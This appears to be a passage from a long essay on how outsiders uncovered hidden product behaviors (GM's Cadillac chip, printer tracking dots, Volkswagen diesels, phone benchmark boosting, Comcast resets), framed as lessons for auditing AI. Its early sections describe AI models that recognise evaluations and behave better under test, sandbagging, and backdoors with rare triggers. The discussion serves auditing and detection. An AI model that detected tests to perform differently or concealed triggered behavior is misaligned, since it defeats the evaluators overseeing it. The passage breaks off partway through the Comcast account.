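# Hidden Behaviors in Deployed Technology: How Outsiders Found Them and What That Means for Auditing AI

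## What counts as a hidden behavior, and what an outsider can examine

In 1991 General Motors designed a new chip for the engine computers of its Cadillacs because customers had complained that the cars stalled. The chip fed the engine extra fuel whenever the heating or air conditioning was on, which nearly tripled the car's carbon monoxide emissions. GM did not disclose this to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found out in the autumn of 1993 from its own routine tests, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995).

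A hidden behavior is something a product does that its maker has not told users or regulators about, even if no one meant to keep it secret. Outsiders have found hidden behaviors in color printers, diesel cars, phones, music CDs, trains and AI services. An outsider is someone who examines a product without the maker's internal documents, staff or permission, such as a university laboratory that tests a rented car or a hobbyist who takes apart a phone's software. The EPA is a borderline case. According to GM's account in WardsAuto, the company had lent the agency several cars to help it draft new rules on air conditioning and emissions. The agency therefore had permission to test the cars, but GM had not told it about the chip.

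Some products mark their output. Many color laser printers, for instance, print tiny dots on each page in a pattern that identifies the machine. Other products report on their users by sending telemetry (data about a product's use or condition) back to the maker. A third type performs differently under some condition, called the trigger, as the Cadillacs did when a driver turned on the heater. How an outsider can find the behavior depends on its type. A single printed page may be enough to reveal a mark, but an outsider can detect a change in performance only by comparing the product with and without the trigger, usually before knowing what the trigger is.

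### Defeat devices

The car industry has a legal term for the conditional kind. The definition of a "defeat device" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1803-01* has two layers. It starts from the "auxiliary emission control device": any element of design, software included, that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or any other parameter in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. That much is legal. Such a device becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective under conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal driving, unless one of four exceptions applies:

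1. The official driving cycles or fuel-economy tests substantially include those conditions.
2. The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
3. The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
4. The device is for emergency vehicles only, and keeps them from losing speed, torque or power because of an abnormal state of the emission controls, such as an overloaded soot trap.

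The first exception follows from the rule's purpose, although it looks like a loophole. If the test includes the condition, the regulator measures the higher emissions and counts them against the limit, so nothing stays hidden.

The definition does not require intent, or that the device recognize a test. Summaries of the law often add the second requirement. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), for example, describes the legal concept as a component that detects test conditions and then alters the vehicle's operation. Volkswagen's software did that, but the regulation also covers a device that merely responds to the heater switch. The heavy-duty version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, is nearly identical. For heavy-duty engines, the Code also lets the EPA test under conditions of normal use and requires the manufacturer to show that any design the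 agency investigates has no defeat device.

*How They Did It*, a study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, divides a defeat device into two parts. The "monitor" determines whether the observed conditions rule out an emissions test, and "modify" changes the vehicle's behavior when they do. In the Cadillacs, the climate control served as the monitor, and the richer fuel mixture was the modification. Official tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be undergoing one.

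The EPA measured up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile with the climate control on, against a limit of 3.4. The engine was burning so much extra fuel that the catalytic converter could not clean up the exhaust, according to the Justice Department's *General Motors to Begin Cadillac Recall* (1996). GM agreed to spend about $45 million: $11 million on a fine, more than $25 million on recalling and refitting 470,000 cars, and the rest on projects to offset the pollution. By the time the recall began, it covered as many as 587,000 cars.

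According to WardsAuto, GM wrote that the cars met every standard on the federal test, that fuel enrichment was an accepted industry practice, and that the dispute was a difference of opinion about the rules for driving outside the test. GM acknowledged that emissions rose more on the Cadillac than on most vehicles. It also reported the government's narrower objection, which was that enrichment should occur only while the air-conditioning compressor was engaged, not whenever the climate control was in use. Passing the federal test seems to me a weak defense, since the rule on defeat devices exists to cover driving that the test leaves out.

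### One-sided error

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. If it treats an ordinary drive as a test, the car runs clean for a while and the maker loses a little of the dirty mode's benefit. If it treats a test as an ordinary drive, the car pollutes in front of the regulator's instruments. Only the second mistake is serious for the maker. As Contag and colleagues point out, the monitor therefore doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it keeps the car in clean mode unless something rules out a test. For example, a Cadillac ran in its clean mode on a mild day with the climate control off, although nobody was testing it.

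The official test is the worst place for an outsider to look for a defeat device. Its conditions are standardized and public so that independent laboratories can repeat it, but this means the manufacturer can read them too. Contag and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to discover a software defeat device during such a test. The manufacturer installed the device to change how the car runs on the road, so an outsider who measures there can observe its effect without knowing the trigger.

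A backdoor, by contrast, is built to appear only when a secret trigger is present, such as a particular string of characters, and the product otherwise works normally. If a hidden behavior appears in a share *p* of ordinary uses, someone who observes *n* independent uses will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If Cadillac owners had the climate control on for three trips in ten, ten trips would have a 97 percent chance of including the dirty mode. If a backdoor's trigger turned up by chance in one use out of a billion, a million observed uses would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and whoever builds a backdoor can choose a far rarer trigger.

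People can encounter a hidden behavior without noticing it. Cadillac owners drove in the dirty mode for about two years before the EPA's tests, but carbon monoxide has no color or smell. To find the behavior, someone had to measure the emissions with an instrument while the climate control was on.

### What there is to examine

An outsider can examine four kinds of evidence. The first is the product's output, such as a printed page or a chatbot's answer. The second is its performance in ordinary use as well as in the official test, such as how much a car emits or how fast a connection runs. The third is traffic and logs, meaning the data a device sends over the network and the records it keeps of its own activity. The fourth is the program code, including firmware, the software stored in a device that controls its hardware. Static analysis means examining code without running it, and reverse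 engineering means working out how a product functions from the product itself. Code takes the most effort to examine, but it best explains why a product behaves as it does. For example, a tailpipe measurement could show that carbon monoxide rose when a car's climate control was on, but the reason was in the instructions on the chip.

Auditors classify what an outsider can examine by level of access. Someone with black-box access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the system's internals, which for ordinary software means the code.

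In an AI service, a hidden behavior can come from the model's weights or from its system prompt. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation uses the model's weights, which are billions of numbers in current models. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training process adjusts them over an enormous amount of text until the predictions are good, and further training turns the result into an assistant. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights. When the model handles a particular input, it also produces intermediate values known as activations. A company that offers the model as a service usually adds a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that instructs the model, for example, to keep to certain topics or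 adopt a certain tone. The user normally does not see the system prompt, but it is written in plain language that anyone who obtains it can read.

White-box access to a model covers its weights and activations, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). The term "gray-box", for access between white-box and black-box, is used less consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for partial views of the model at work, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities behind its word choices. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for the logs, system prompts and tool records held by a business that runs somebody else's model. Auditors also use the term "outside-the-box" for access to source code, training data and internal test results, which outsiders by definition lack.

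How much it helps an auditor to see a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing the internals. But seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to one input as its response to another. This second task is much closer to the search for a hidden behavior, although both tasks used small classifiers trained for the study, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for large models.

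*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. The main exceptions are models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose makers publish at least some of the details. Cars and phones contain their own firmware, which an owner with patience and the right tools can often extract. A chatbot's user can't do this because the model runs on the company's machines. Downloading a model gives white-box access to its weights, but these are harder to interpret than firmware. Someone reading a car's firmware can identify the monitor by finding the line that checks the climate control, whereas a model's weights contain no such line.

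### Undisclosed, unintended, illegal

Whether a behavior was undisclosed, whether it was unintended and whether it was illegal are separate questions, so a hidden behavior is not by itself proof of cheating. The Cadillac chip was undisclosed, and the government considered it illegal, but the pollution looks like a side effect of a repair.

In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of installing engine software in diesel vehicles without disclosing it. PBS reported at the time that regulators were not yet calling the software a defeat device, though they had spent a year asking the company for an explanation and had not received a suitable one. In May, a Justice Department complaint alleged that the software included one or more defeat devices, according to the EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*. Failure to disclose was an offense on its own, and it was easier to establish because the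 agency only had to find the software and compare it with what the company had declared.

Intent is harder still to pin down in AI, where a behavior may have no author. Ferrara carries the idea of a defeat device over to AI models with a definition that leaves intent out. A model contains a defeat device if some property π of its input meets three conditions:

- π occurs at different rates in evaluation and in real use.
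- The model's outputs differ systematically depending on π, and neither the model nor its operator declares this.
- On the evaluation's stated criterion, the model scores better on average in evaluation than in real use, by at least some amount Δ greater than zero.

The Cadillac chip meets all three conditions with the climate control as π, so this formal version is closer to the regulation than Ferrara's summary of the law. The formal version excludes a model that does worse on unfamiliar material, and one that openly refuses a dangerous request, since that refusal is declared. It includes sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, because a low score on a test for dangerous abilities counts as a pass.

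Ferrara calls a defeat device engineered if an operator put it there and emergent if it arose in training without anyone designing it. The AI counterpart of the monitor would be evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which training might produce even if nobody asked for it. Ferrara argues that emergent defeat devices already exist in leading models, but presents this as a working hypothesis because critics interpret some of the key experiments differently. If the hypothesis is right, disclosure rules have a gap. A regulator can ask a carmaker what its engine software does, since somebody wrote it, but an AI company may not know about a defeat device that emerged in training.

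### The selection problem

It is unclear how many hidden behaviors remain undiscovered. The number of known cases is a poor guide, because it depends on how hard people looked.

For decades, emissions cheating came to light one case at a time. GM, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen had all paid fines over defeat devices before the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, PBS reported. In September 2015, the EPA began systematically screening light-duty vehicles. The screening uncovered at least eight undisclosed pieces of software in Fiat Chrysler diesels, according to the agency's statement in Fleet Maintenance. Follow-up tests also exposed the Cummins engines in nearly a million Ram trucks from 2013 to 2019, Courthouse News reported. Some of those trucks had been on the road for two years before the screening started.

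Accounting research has estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. The share of firms that commit fraud equals the share that commit it and get caught, divided by the probability that a fraudulent firm gets caught, which is normally unknown. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that probability using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. New auditors, short sellers and journalists then examined the books of Andersen's former clients, roughly a fifth of large listed US companies. Assuming these clients had committed fraud no more often than other firms, the paper compared the frauds revealed in the two groups to estimate the share that ordinary scrutiny catches. Its best estimate is one in three (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45 percent). The true figure may be lower, since even intense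 scrutiny misses some cases.

There is no reason to expect the same fraction for cars or chatbots. The record is also biased toward behaviors that are easy to detect, which is a bigger problem for judging detection methods. Anyone who measures in the right place can detect a device with one-sided error, so defeat devices get found and make up much of the list of cases. A well-made backdoor would hardly ever be found, so its absence from the list is poor evidence that backdoors are rare.

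## Examining the output: the tracking dots of color laser printers

The tracking dots of color laser printers have no trigger. A printer that makes them puts them on every color page, but they are yellow and less than a millimeter wide, so hardly anyone notices them on white paper.

The dots came to wide attention on November 22, 2004, when PC World published *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004). In the article, Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, said that the company's laser printers and copiers wrote their serial number in yellow dots on every printout. A chip near the laser added the dots an instant before printing. Crean said Xerox had developed the method about 20 years earlier because several countries were uneasy about allowing in color copiers that could forge banknotes. Lorelei Pagano of the US Secret Service, which investigates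 counterfeiting, said the agency determined the brand and serial number of the machine behind a forgery and then contacted the manufacturer, which might have a record of the customer.

### Who knew first

Outsiders did not discover the marks. Five years before the PC World article, Weinstein (1999), in *IDs in Color Copies*, reported that an anti-counterfeiting expert at Xerox had confirmed in conversation that the company's color machines hid an identification number in every copy and print. The copier trade had known this for years, according to Weinstein, and the Wall Street Journal had covered it, but many people still thought it was an urban legend. Route Fifty (2000) repeated the story a few months later. Rosengart (2004), in *Technology (2004)*, presented Canon Germany with a mock award for the same practice and complained that the user manuals did not mention it.

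Xerox mentioned a "marking and banknote recognition system" in German documentation for one of its models but did not explain what the marks contained. Its employees' accounts were incomplete too. The expert told Weinstein that Xerox had tried to include the date and time but had dropped them, at least temporarily, because customers did not set the machines' clocks properly. Crean mentioned only the serial number. An outsider would have to read the code in the dots to check either account.

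### Comparing pages

The PC World article prompted the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, to investigate. Robert Lee, a computer science student who had just graduated from Yale, spent two months in the summer of 2005 looking at color prints under a blue LED, Metroactive reported. Yellow toner absorbs blue light, so the dots look black under the LED. The dots are also visible under magnification, and the team photographed them with a $60 children's microscope.

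EFF began at local print shops, where the team printed eight specially designed test sheets. On Xerox pages, the dots lay within a half-inch by one-inch rectangle that repeated across the sheet. The rectangle had 8 rows and 15 columns of possible dot positions. The team guessed that each column was an eight-bit binary number, with a dot for 1 and a gap for 0, and got 15 numbers that meant nothing to them. They did not know the machines' serial numbers, and they worried that the code might be encrypted. They made even less progress with Canon's dots, which did not fit into a rectangle.

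EFF therefore asked the public to print the same eight sheets, in order, on any color laser printer they could use. Volunteers were to include the printer's configuration page, or at least its model and, if possible, its serial number, and to keep each printer's pages in a separate folder. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* reports that Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, said EFF received several hundred sets from about 100 models.

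With these samples and their own prints, the researchers could compare pages that differed in one known respect. When they printed the same page repeatedly on one printer, only the time changed. Schoen noticed that the right-hand part of the grid stayed constant while other parts changed in small steps. The constant part had to describe the machine, and the part that advanced seemed to record the time.

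Lee and Schoen worked with two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, who transcribed the dots into text files, and with Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who modified a scanner to shine extra blue light on the pages. The modification proved unnecessary because, as Schoen (2007) later explained in *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, an ordinary color scanner already records blue separately, and image software can discard the red and green. Decoding the dots took about a week once the printouts had arrived, and Schoen put the total cost at under $1,000.

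### The DocuColor code

EFF published the solution for Xerox's DocuColor line in October 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the top row and leftmost column of the 15 by 8 grid only catch reading errors. That leaves 14 columns of seven positions each, or up to 14 seven-bit bytes. From top to bottom, the positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of the positions that have a dot.

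The serial number is in columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, counted from the left, with two decimal digits in each. In the guide's example, the serial number 00654321 becomes the column values 00, 65, 43 and 21. To print 65, the machine needs dots at 64 and 1. For 43 it needs 32, 8, 2 and 1, and for 21 it needs 16, 4 and 1. On the page, the columns appear in reverse order:

| Row | Column 11 (value 21) | Column 12 (value 43) | Column 13 (value 65) | Column 14 (value 00) |
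|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Parity | | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |

The top row is used to give every column an odd number of dots, a rule called odd parity. The value 21 already has three dots, so its column needs no parity dot. The values 65, 43 and 00 have two, four and zero dots, so each needs one more. The leftmost column does the same for every row except the top one. If a reader gets one dot wrong, one column and usually one row will have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross. If only a column has an even number, the mistake is in the top row.

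In Schoen's list of the 14 bytes, four hold the serial number, and the year, month, day, hour and minute take one each. One byte was still unexplained, and the rest were unused.

The key also decodes the pattern that had baffled the team that summer, which came from a DocuColor 12 at a copy shop on Sacramento Street in San Francisco. The researchers had read eight bits per column, so they counted the parity dot as 128. They had also written the results in hexadecimal (base 16), which hid the decimal digits. Their values for columns 14 to 11 were 15, 85, 1C and B9, or 21, 133, 28 and 185 in decimal. Without the parity dots these become 21, 05, 28 and 57, so the serial number was 21052857. The columns for the date and time read 5, 6, 21, 12 and 50, so the machine printed the sheet at 12:50 on June 21, 2005, by its own clock.

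EFF announced the result in *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. It acknowledged that the Secret Service had already admitted to an arrangement with selected manufacturers, but presented the contents of the code as new. The date and time were new, and had surprised Schoen, but Crean had disclosed a year earlier that the code included the serial number. Anyone could now also read this information, although Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could.

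The vendors did not dispute the finding. *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers* (Musgrove, 2005) reports that a Xerox spokesman confirmed the codes and said the company was assisting an agency that had asked for help. Hewlett-Packard (HP) said only that it took part in anti-counterfeiting measures. The Secret Service insisted that the marks served no other purpose.

The method depended on the code storing each fact in its own part of the grid. If Xerox had encrypted the data properly, a one-minute difference in printing time could have changed dots all over the grid. Comparing pages would still have shown that a mark existed, but probably not what it meant.

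### The Dresden study and its masking tool

Richter, Escher and colleagues automated the work that Lee had done with a lamp in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). Their software finds the dots in a scan, identifies the pattern and decodes what it can. They tested it on 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Some of the prints came from a German research center that had studied the dots in 2005.

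The prints contained four code patterns, with 48, 64, 69 and 98 points. The 98-point pattern matches the 14 × 7 data positions of the DocuColor grid. Only one of the four was new, although The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) described all four as discoveries. Moody reported in *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* that the researchers could extract the manufacturer and serial number in every case, and the date and time for some printers. This was a large advance on 2007, when Schoen listed most codes other than Xerox's as unread or only partly read.

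The group also released a tool that hides the code by adding more dots, since the user cannot stop the printer from adding its own. The user prints and scans a test page, and the software uses the scan to work out where the printer places its grid. It then adds yellow dots to the document at positions that the code could use but has left empty. If it filled every position in a DocuColor grid, all the serial number columns would read 127. Schoen had been skeptical of such decoys in 2007, because random specks would not work if they could be distinguished from the printer's own dots. The Dresden tool addresses this by copying the grid's spacing. If a document has already been scanned, cleaning the blank areas of the image is enough to hide the code.

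### What the dots have proved

Police and manufacturers used the marks. Xerox's expert told Weinstein in 1999 that the company received a couple of decoding requests a week from within the United States, and Dutch railway police used printer codes in 2004 to investigate a large ticket forgery. Convictions that depended on the marks are harder to find. Musgrove could not establish in 2005 whether the dots had ever led to an arrest. The Secret Service had reported a drop of about 30 percent in counterfeiting attempts with color copiers, according to Weinstein, but the copiers also had other defenses, such as flooding a suspected banknote with cyan toner.

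The best-known case involves Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. Global News reported that security experts had spotted yellow dots on the published document and said the dots could have led the government to her. The Register and TU Dresden later said the dots had helped to catch her.

The FBI's account of the investigation does not support this. In *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, Garrick (2017) wrote that the news outlet gave the agency a copy of the report, and that creases in it suggested someone had carried a printout from the building. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed the outlet from a work computer. She admitted the leak when the FBI questioned her. Garrick did not mention any dots. The affidavit only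 had to show probable cause and left out some of what the FBI knew, so someone may have decoded the dots too. But they would have identified a printer and perhaps a time, and the agency already knew from its own records who had printed the report. Fortune (2017) also judged the computer records to be a far bigger giveaway.

In January 2025, Pokémon card collectors examined supposed prototypes from 1995 and 1996 that the grading company CGC had certified as authentic. On many of the cards, they found tracking dots that encoded a 2024 printing date. CGC acknowledged the problem and asked owners to return the cards for investigation. The collectors had read the dots using a code published by other outsiders, without help from a manufacturer or a government.

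### Disclosure since 2005

EFF says it requested records from ten federal agencies and received some from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing in December 2008. In 2015, it said that some of the documents it had obtained suggested a secret agreement between governments and all major makers of color laser printers, but that it still did not know whether this was correct. When the Dresden group asked the manufacturers, most declined to comment. One referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and to an international group of central banks that fights counterfeiting, but neither could help.

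The data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had more standing to ask because it was a customer. ULD's *Vorsicht* (2019) reports that the authority asked about tracking codes before it acquired a new printer and copier, and received only a general letter about banknote recognition. Its staff then used a pocket microscope and found the dots on every color copy. They concluded that such a device does not meet the requirement for data protection by design in Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because it marks pages without telling the user and offers no way to turn the marks off.

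The manufacturer, which ULD did not name, replied that it took part in the anti-counterfeiting system voluntarily and could not give details because it had promised confidentiality. It also denied responsibility under data protection law, arguing that the customer does the printing. ULD kept the machine and advised its staff to print in black and white when in doubt. ULD was assessing its own equipment and did not issue an order against the manufacturer. By the end of 2026, it seems that no court had ruled on the dots and no manufacturer had published its code.

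### Unread codes and missing dots

Outsiders can use the dots to identify a printer even when they can't decode them. Some models leave out the date and time and print the same pattern on every page, so anyone with access to a suspected machine can print a new page and compare its dots with those on the original document. In 2007, outsiders could do no more than this with Canon's dots, which Schoen described as highly chaotic, although the pattern repeated. They had worked out the structure of HP's code but not its meaning, and had partly decoded the date and time in the code used by Epson and Konica Minolta.

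Showing that a printer leaves no mark is much harder. On EFF's list of tested models, "no" means only that nobody saw yellow dots. EFF saw none from HP's Color LaserJet 8500 series, for example, but suspected another kind of mark because most other models in the LaserJet line had dots. A "yes" is not conclusive either, since a few printers produce similar specks when they mix colors or need calibration. Results for one model are also weak evidence about the rest of a brand. The Register reported that Brother printers in the Dresden sample seemed to carry no codes, but EFF's list has two Brother models with dots.

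In 2017 EFF stopped updating its list and warned that all recent color laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, including the models it had listed as free of dots. Marks can also take forms other than dots on paper. For example, Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, put marks in its prompts, as a later section describes.

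## Measuring products in ordinary use: diesel cars, internet connections and phones

Unlike a tracking dot, a phone's speed or a car's emissions reveal little until someone compares them with a second measurement. The conclusion depends on how the two measurements differ. If a phone runs faster in a speed test than in a game, the game may demand more of the phone. If it runs faster in a speed test than in an exact copy of that test under another name, its software is almost certainly checking the app's name.

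In a paired test, the tester measures a product twice and changes one thing in between. In a disguised test, that one thing is whatever the product could use to detect the test, such as the test's name. Outsiders rarely manage to keep everything else the same, and any other difference between the measurements is a confounder because it could also explain the result.

### The West Virginia road study

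Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. In 2011, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times as much NOx on the road as European limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted similar measurements for diesel cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter, so it hired West Virginia University's engine laboratory. The first contact came in November 2012 through Horiba, a maker of emissions instruments, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

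Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, called the three cars Vehicles A, B and C to avoid naming their makes. A was a Volkswagen Jetta, B a Volkswagen Passat and C a BMW X5. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The team rented A and C and got B from a private owner. A and B had the same engine but cleaned their exhaust differently. A had a trap that stores NOx on a catalyst and breaks it down whenever the engine briefly runs on extra fuel. B and C injected a urea solution into the exhaust to convert NOx on a catalyst.

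The team loaded each car with a Horiba analyzer, which measured the exhaust continuously, and its gas bottles. The equipment, driver and passenger together added about 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen and more than 500 to the BMW. The cars drove five routes in California, most of them twice. The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the legal limit of 0.043 grams per kilometer, calculated from the study's results.

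| Route | Length | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Los Angeles highway | 70 km | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 26 km | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Up and down Mount Baldy | 59 km | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego | 21 km | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| San Francisco | 27 km | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Vehicle C largely complied, except on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues described its emissions as at or below the limit on the other routes, although their own averages are slightly above it. They also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometers from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged about six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers per hour, however, its emissions were below the limit, so its exhaust system could evidently work on the road.

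The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested Vehicles A and B on rollers in its certification laboratory. Both easily passed the official test. Vehicle A emitted about half the NOx limit and Vehicle B about a third. The test is based on a drive through Los Angeles, and the study's downtown route followed nearly the same streets. On those streets, Vehicle A emitted about 45 times as much NOx as on the rollers, and Vehicle B about 50 times as much.

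### What the road data could not settle

Driving on the road differed from the laboratory test in many ways besides not being an official test. The cars were about 9 percent heavier on the road, and downtown traffic was slower than in the test cycle. Vehicle A's particle filter sometimes burned off its soot during a drive, which raised NOx emissions by 19 to 97 percent. The comparison between cars was also uneven, because Vehicle C drove through downtown Los Angeles on Memorial Day, when empty streets let it average 38 kilometers per hour, while the Volkswagens averaged 24.

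None of these confounders looks large enough to explain the gap. On the highway run without a filter burn-off, Vehicle A still emitted nearly ten times the limit. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in an official test that includes a cold start. Hard driving doesn't explain the gap well either. CARB also ran a more aggressive laboratory cycle, with highway speeds and strong acceleration. Outside filter burn-offs, Vehicle A emitted about 1.6 times the limit on that cycle, and Vehicle B's emissions were 97 percent below the limit.

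Excluding these explanations still left others besides a defeat device. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as often happens in city traffic, and engineers already knew that diesels emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues suggested that Vehicle B might have a catalyst that was too small or of a different type from Vehicle C's, or that it might inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. That last suggestion came close to what Volkswagen's software did, but tailpipe measurements could not distinguish it from the others. They also took the laboratory results as further confirmation that the two cars were "operating as intended", although a car with a defeat device would also be expected to do well in the official test.

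The team warned against generalizing from three cars. In October 2014, ICCT (2014) combined the American results with road data on European diesels, covering 15 cars and more than 140 hours of driving in total. Testing more cars could show how common the discrepancy was, but finding its cause in a particular model required testing that model under more controlled conditions or reading its software.

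### CARB's further tests and Volkswagen's admission

In a presentation, West Virginia University (2019) credits CARB with having "carried the torch" after the road study. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the high emissions. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars to update their software.

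CARB started testing a recalled car in May 2015. The recall update made little difference on the road, so CARB designed a laboratory cycle that repeatedly ran the second part of the official test. This allowed a much closer comparison than driving in Los Angeles traffic, because the speeds matched the official test and hills, weather and extra instruments could not affect the results. The car injected more urea at startup, but not enough to stop NOx from rising during the cycle, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. CARB shared the results with Volkswagen in July. The company offered further technical explanations, but CARB found that none accounted for the emissions.

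The agencies then told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the problem. On September 3, 2015, the company admitted to them that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued a formal notice on September 18. The notice covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that this was about 482,000 cars in the United States. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that their NOx emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard.

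The outsiders' measurements were essential, but getting the true explanation took a regulator with the power to withhold approval. Volkswagen had kept offering innocent explanations for more than a year after the road study. Outside researchers later found the mechanism in the engine's firmware, as a later section describes. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes how the West Virginia laboratory went on to use the combination of road and roller tests on five Fiat Chrysler diesels.

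### Phones that sped up for named tests

Phone reviewers had an easier job because they could run the same test on the same phone under a different name. These tests, called benchmarks, are programs that give a phone fixed tasks and score how fast it completes them. Every Android program has a package name, which the phone's own software can read. In July 2013, a reader known as AndreiF7 discovered that some versions of Samsung's Galaxy S4 treated certain benchmarks differently from other programs, and the review site AnandTech investigated.

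A phone normally raises its processor speed step by step as the work increases, then lowers it to save power. When the Galaxy S4 detected certain benchmarks, it set the processor to its highest speed at once. One version also raised its temperature limit so that the graphics chip could run faster. Samsung replied that it gave full graphics speed to other full-screen programs, such as the camera and the browser, and that it had not intended to improve benchmark results.

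By October, Lal Shimpi and Klug (2013) had found the processor boost on eight of the 13 devices listed in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, including models from HTC, LG and Asus as well as Samsung. The Motorola, Google Nexus and Nvidia devices on the list did not have it. The benchmarks that triggered it varied by phone. For example, 3DMark and Geekbench 3 triggered it on the Galaxy Note 3 but not on the older Galaxy S4.

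To measure the boost, Lal Shimpi and Klug ran a graphics benchmark called Basemark X on a Note 3, then ran a renamed copy on the same phone. The score was 3.3 percent higher under the real name when the phone drew the images on its screen, and 10 percent higher when it drew them only in memory. A boost to the processor should have raised the score by about 3 percent, and they could not explain the larger gain.

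Another of their comparisons was less reliable. They ran the first version of AndEBench, a processor test that the Note 3 recognized, and then ran the same workload in the second version, which had a different package name. The first version scored 4.4 percent higher. But phone makers had tuned the first version for performance, while the second was unfinished and used more conservative settings, so some of the gap came from differences between the two versions.

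Comparing different phones was an even worse way to measure the effect of cheating. The Note 3 scored about 10 percent higher than the Asus Padfone Infinity in 3DMark, which only the Note 3 boosted. That lead is weak evidence of a benefit from cheating, because the Note 3 also scored 13 percent higher in GFXBench 2.7, which neither phone boosted. The two phones had different graphics software, memory and processor speeds. When the reviewers renamed GFXBench on the Note 3, it scored about the same, which indicated that renaming alone did not slow a program down.

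The gains were small, which made the practice hard to notice from scores alone and hardly worth the bad publicity. AnandTech and benchmark makers responded by giving their tests private package names. This kept phones from recognizing the tests by name, but Lal Shimpi and Klug expected manufacturers to start detecting a benchmark's code or behavior instead, which renaming doesn't change.

### Comcast's forged packets

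In 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, had trouble sharing files over BitTorrent, a system in which users upload pieces of a file to each other. Robb Topolski, a former Intel quality assurance engineer, began investigating the problem in late February, according to All About Jazz's *The Dark Lord of Broadband Tries to Fix Comcast's Image*. He used a packet sniffer, a program that records the packets, or small units of data, that a computer sends and receives. He found unexpected reset packets, which signal a computer to close a connection.

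Topolski suspected that Comcast was sending the resets, but he could not tell from a recording made on one computer. Resets can occur for innocent reasons, and each of these carried the address of the computer at the other end. When EFF, which had decoded Xerox's printer dots two years earlier, asked Comcast about the reports, a representative said that the company did not block or target any application, according to Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007).

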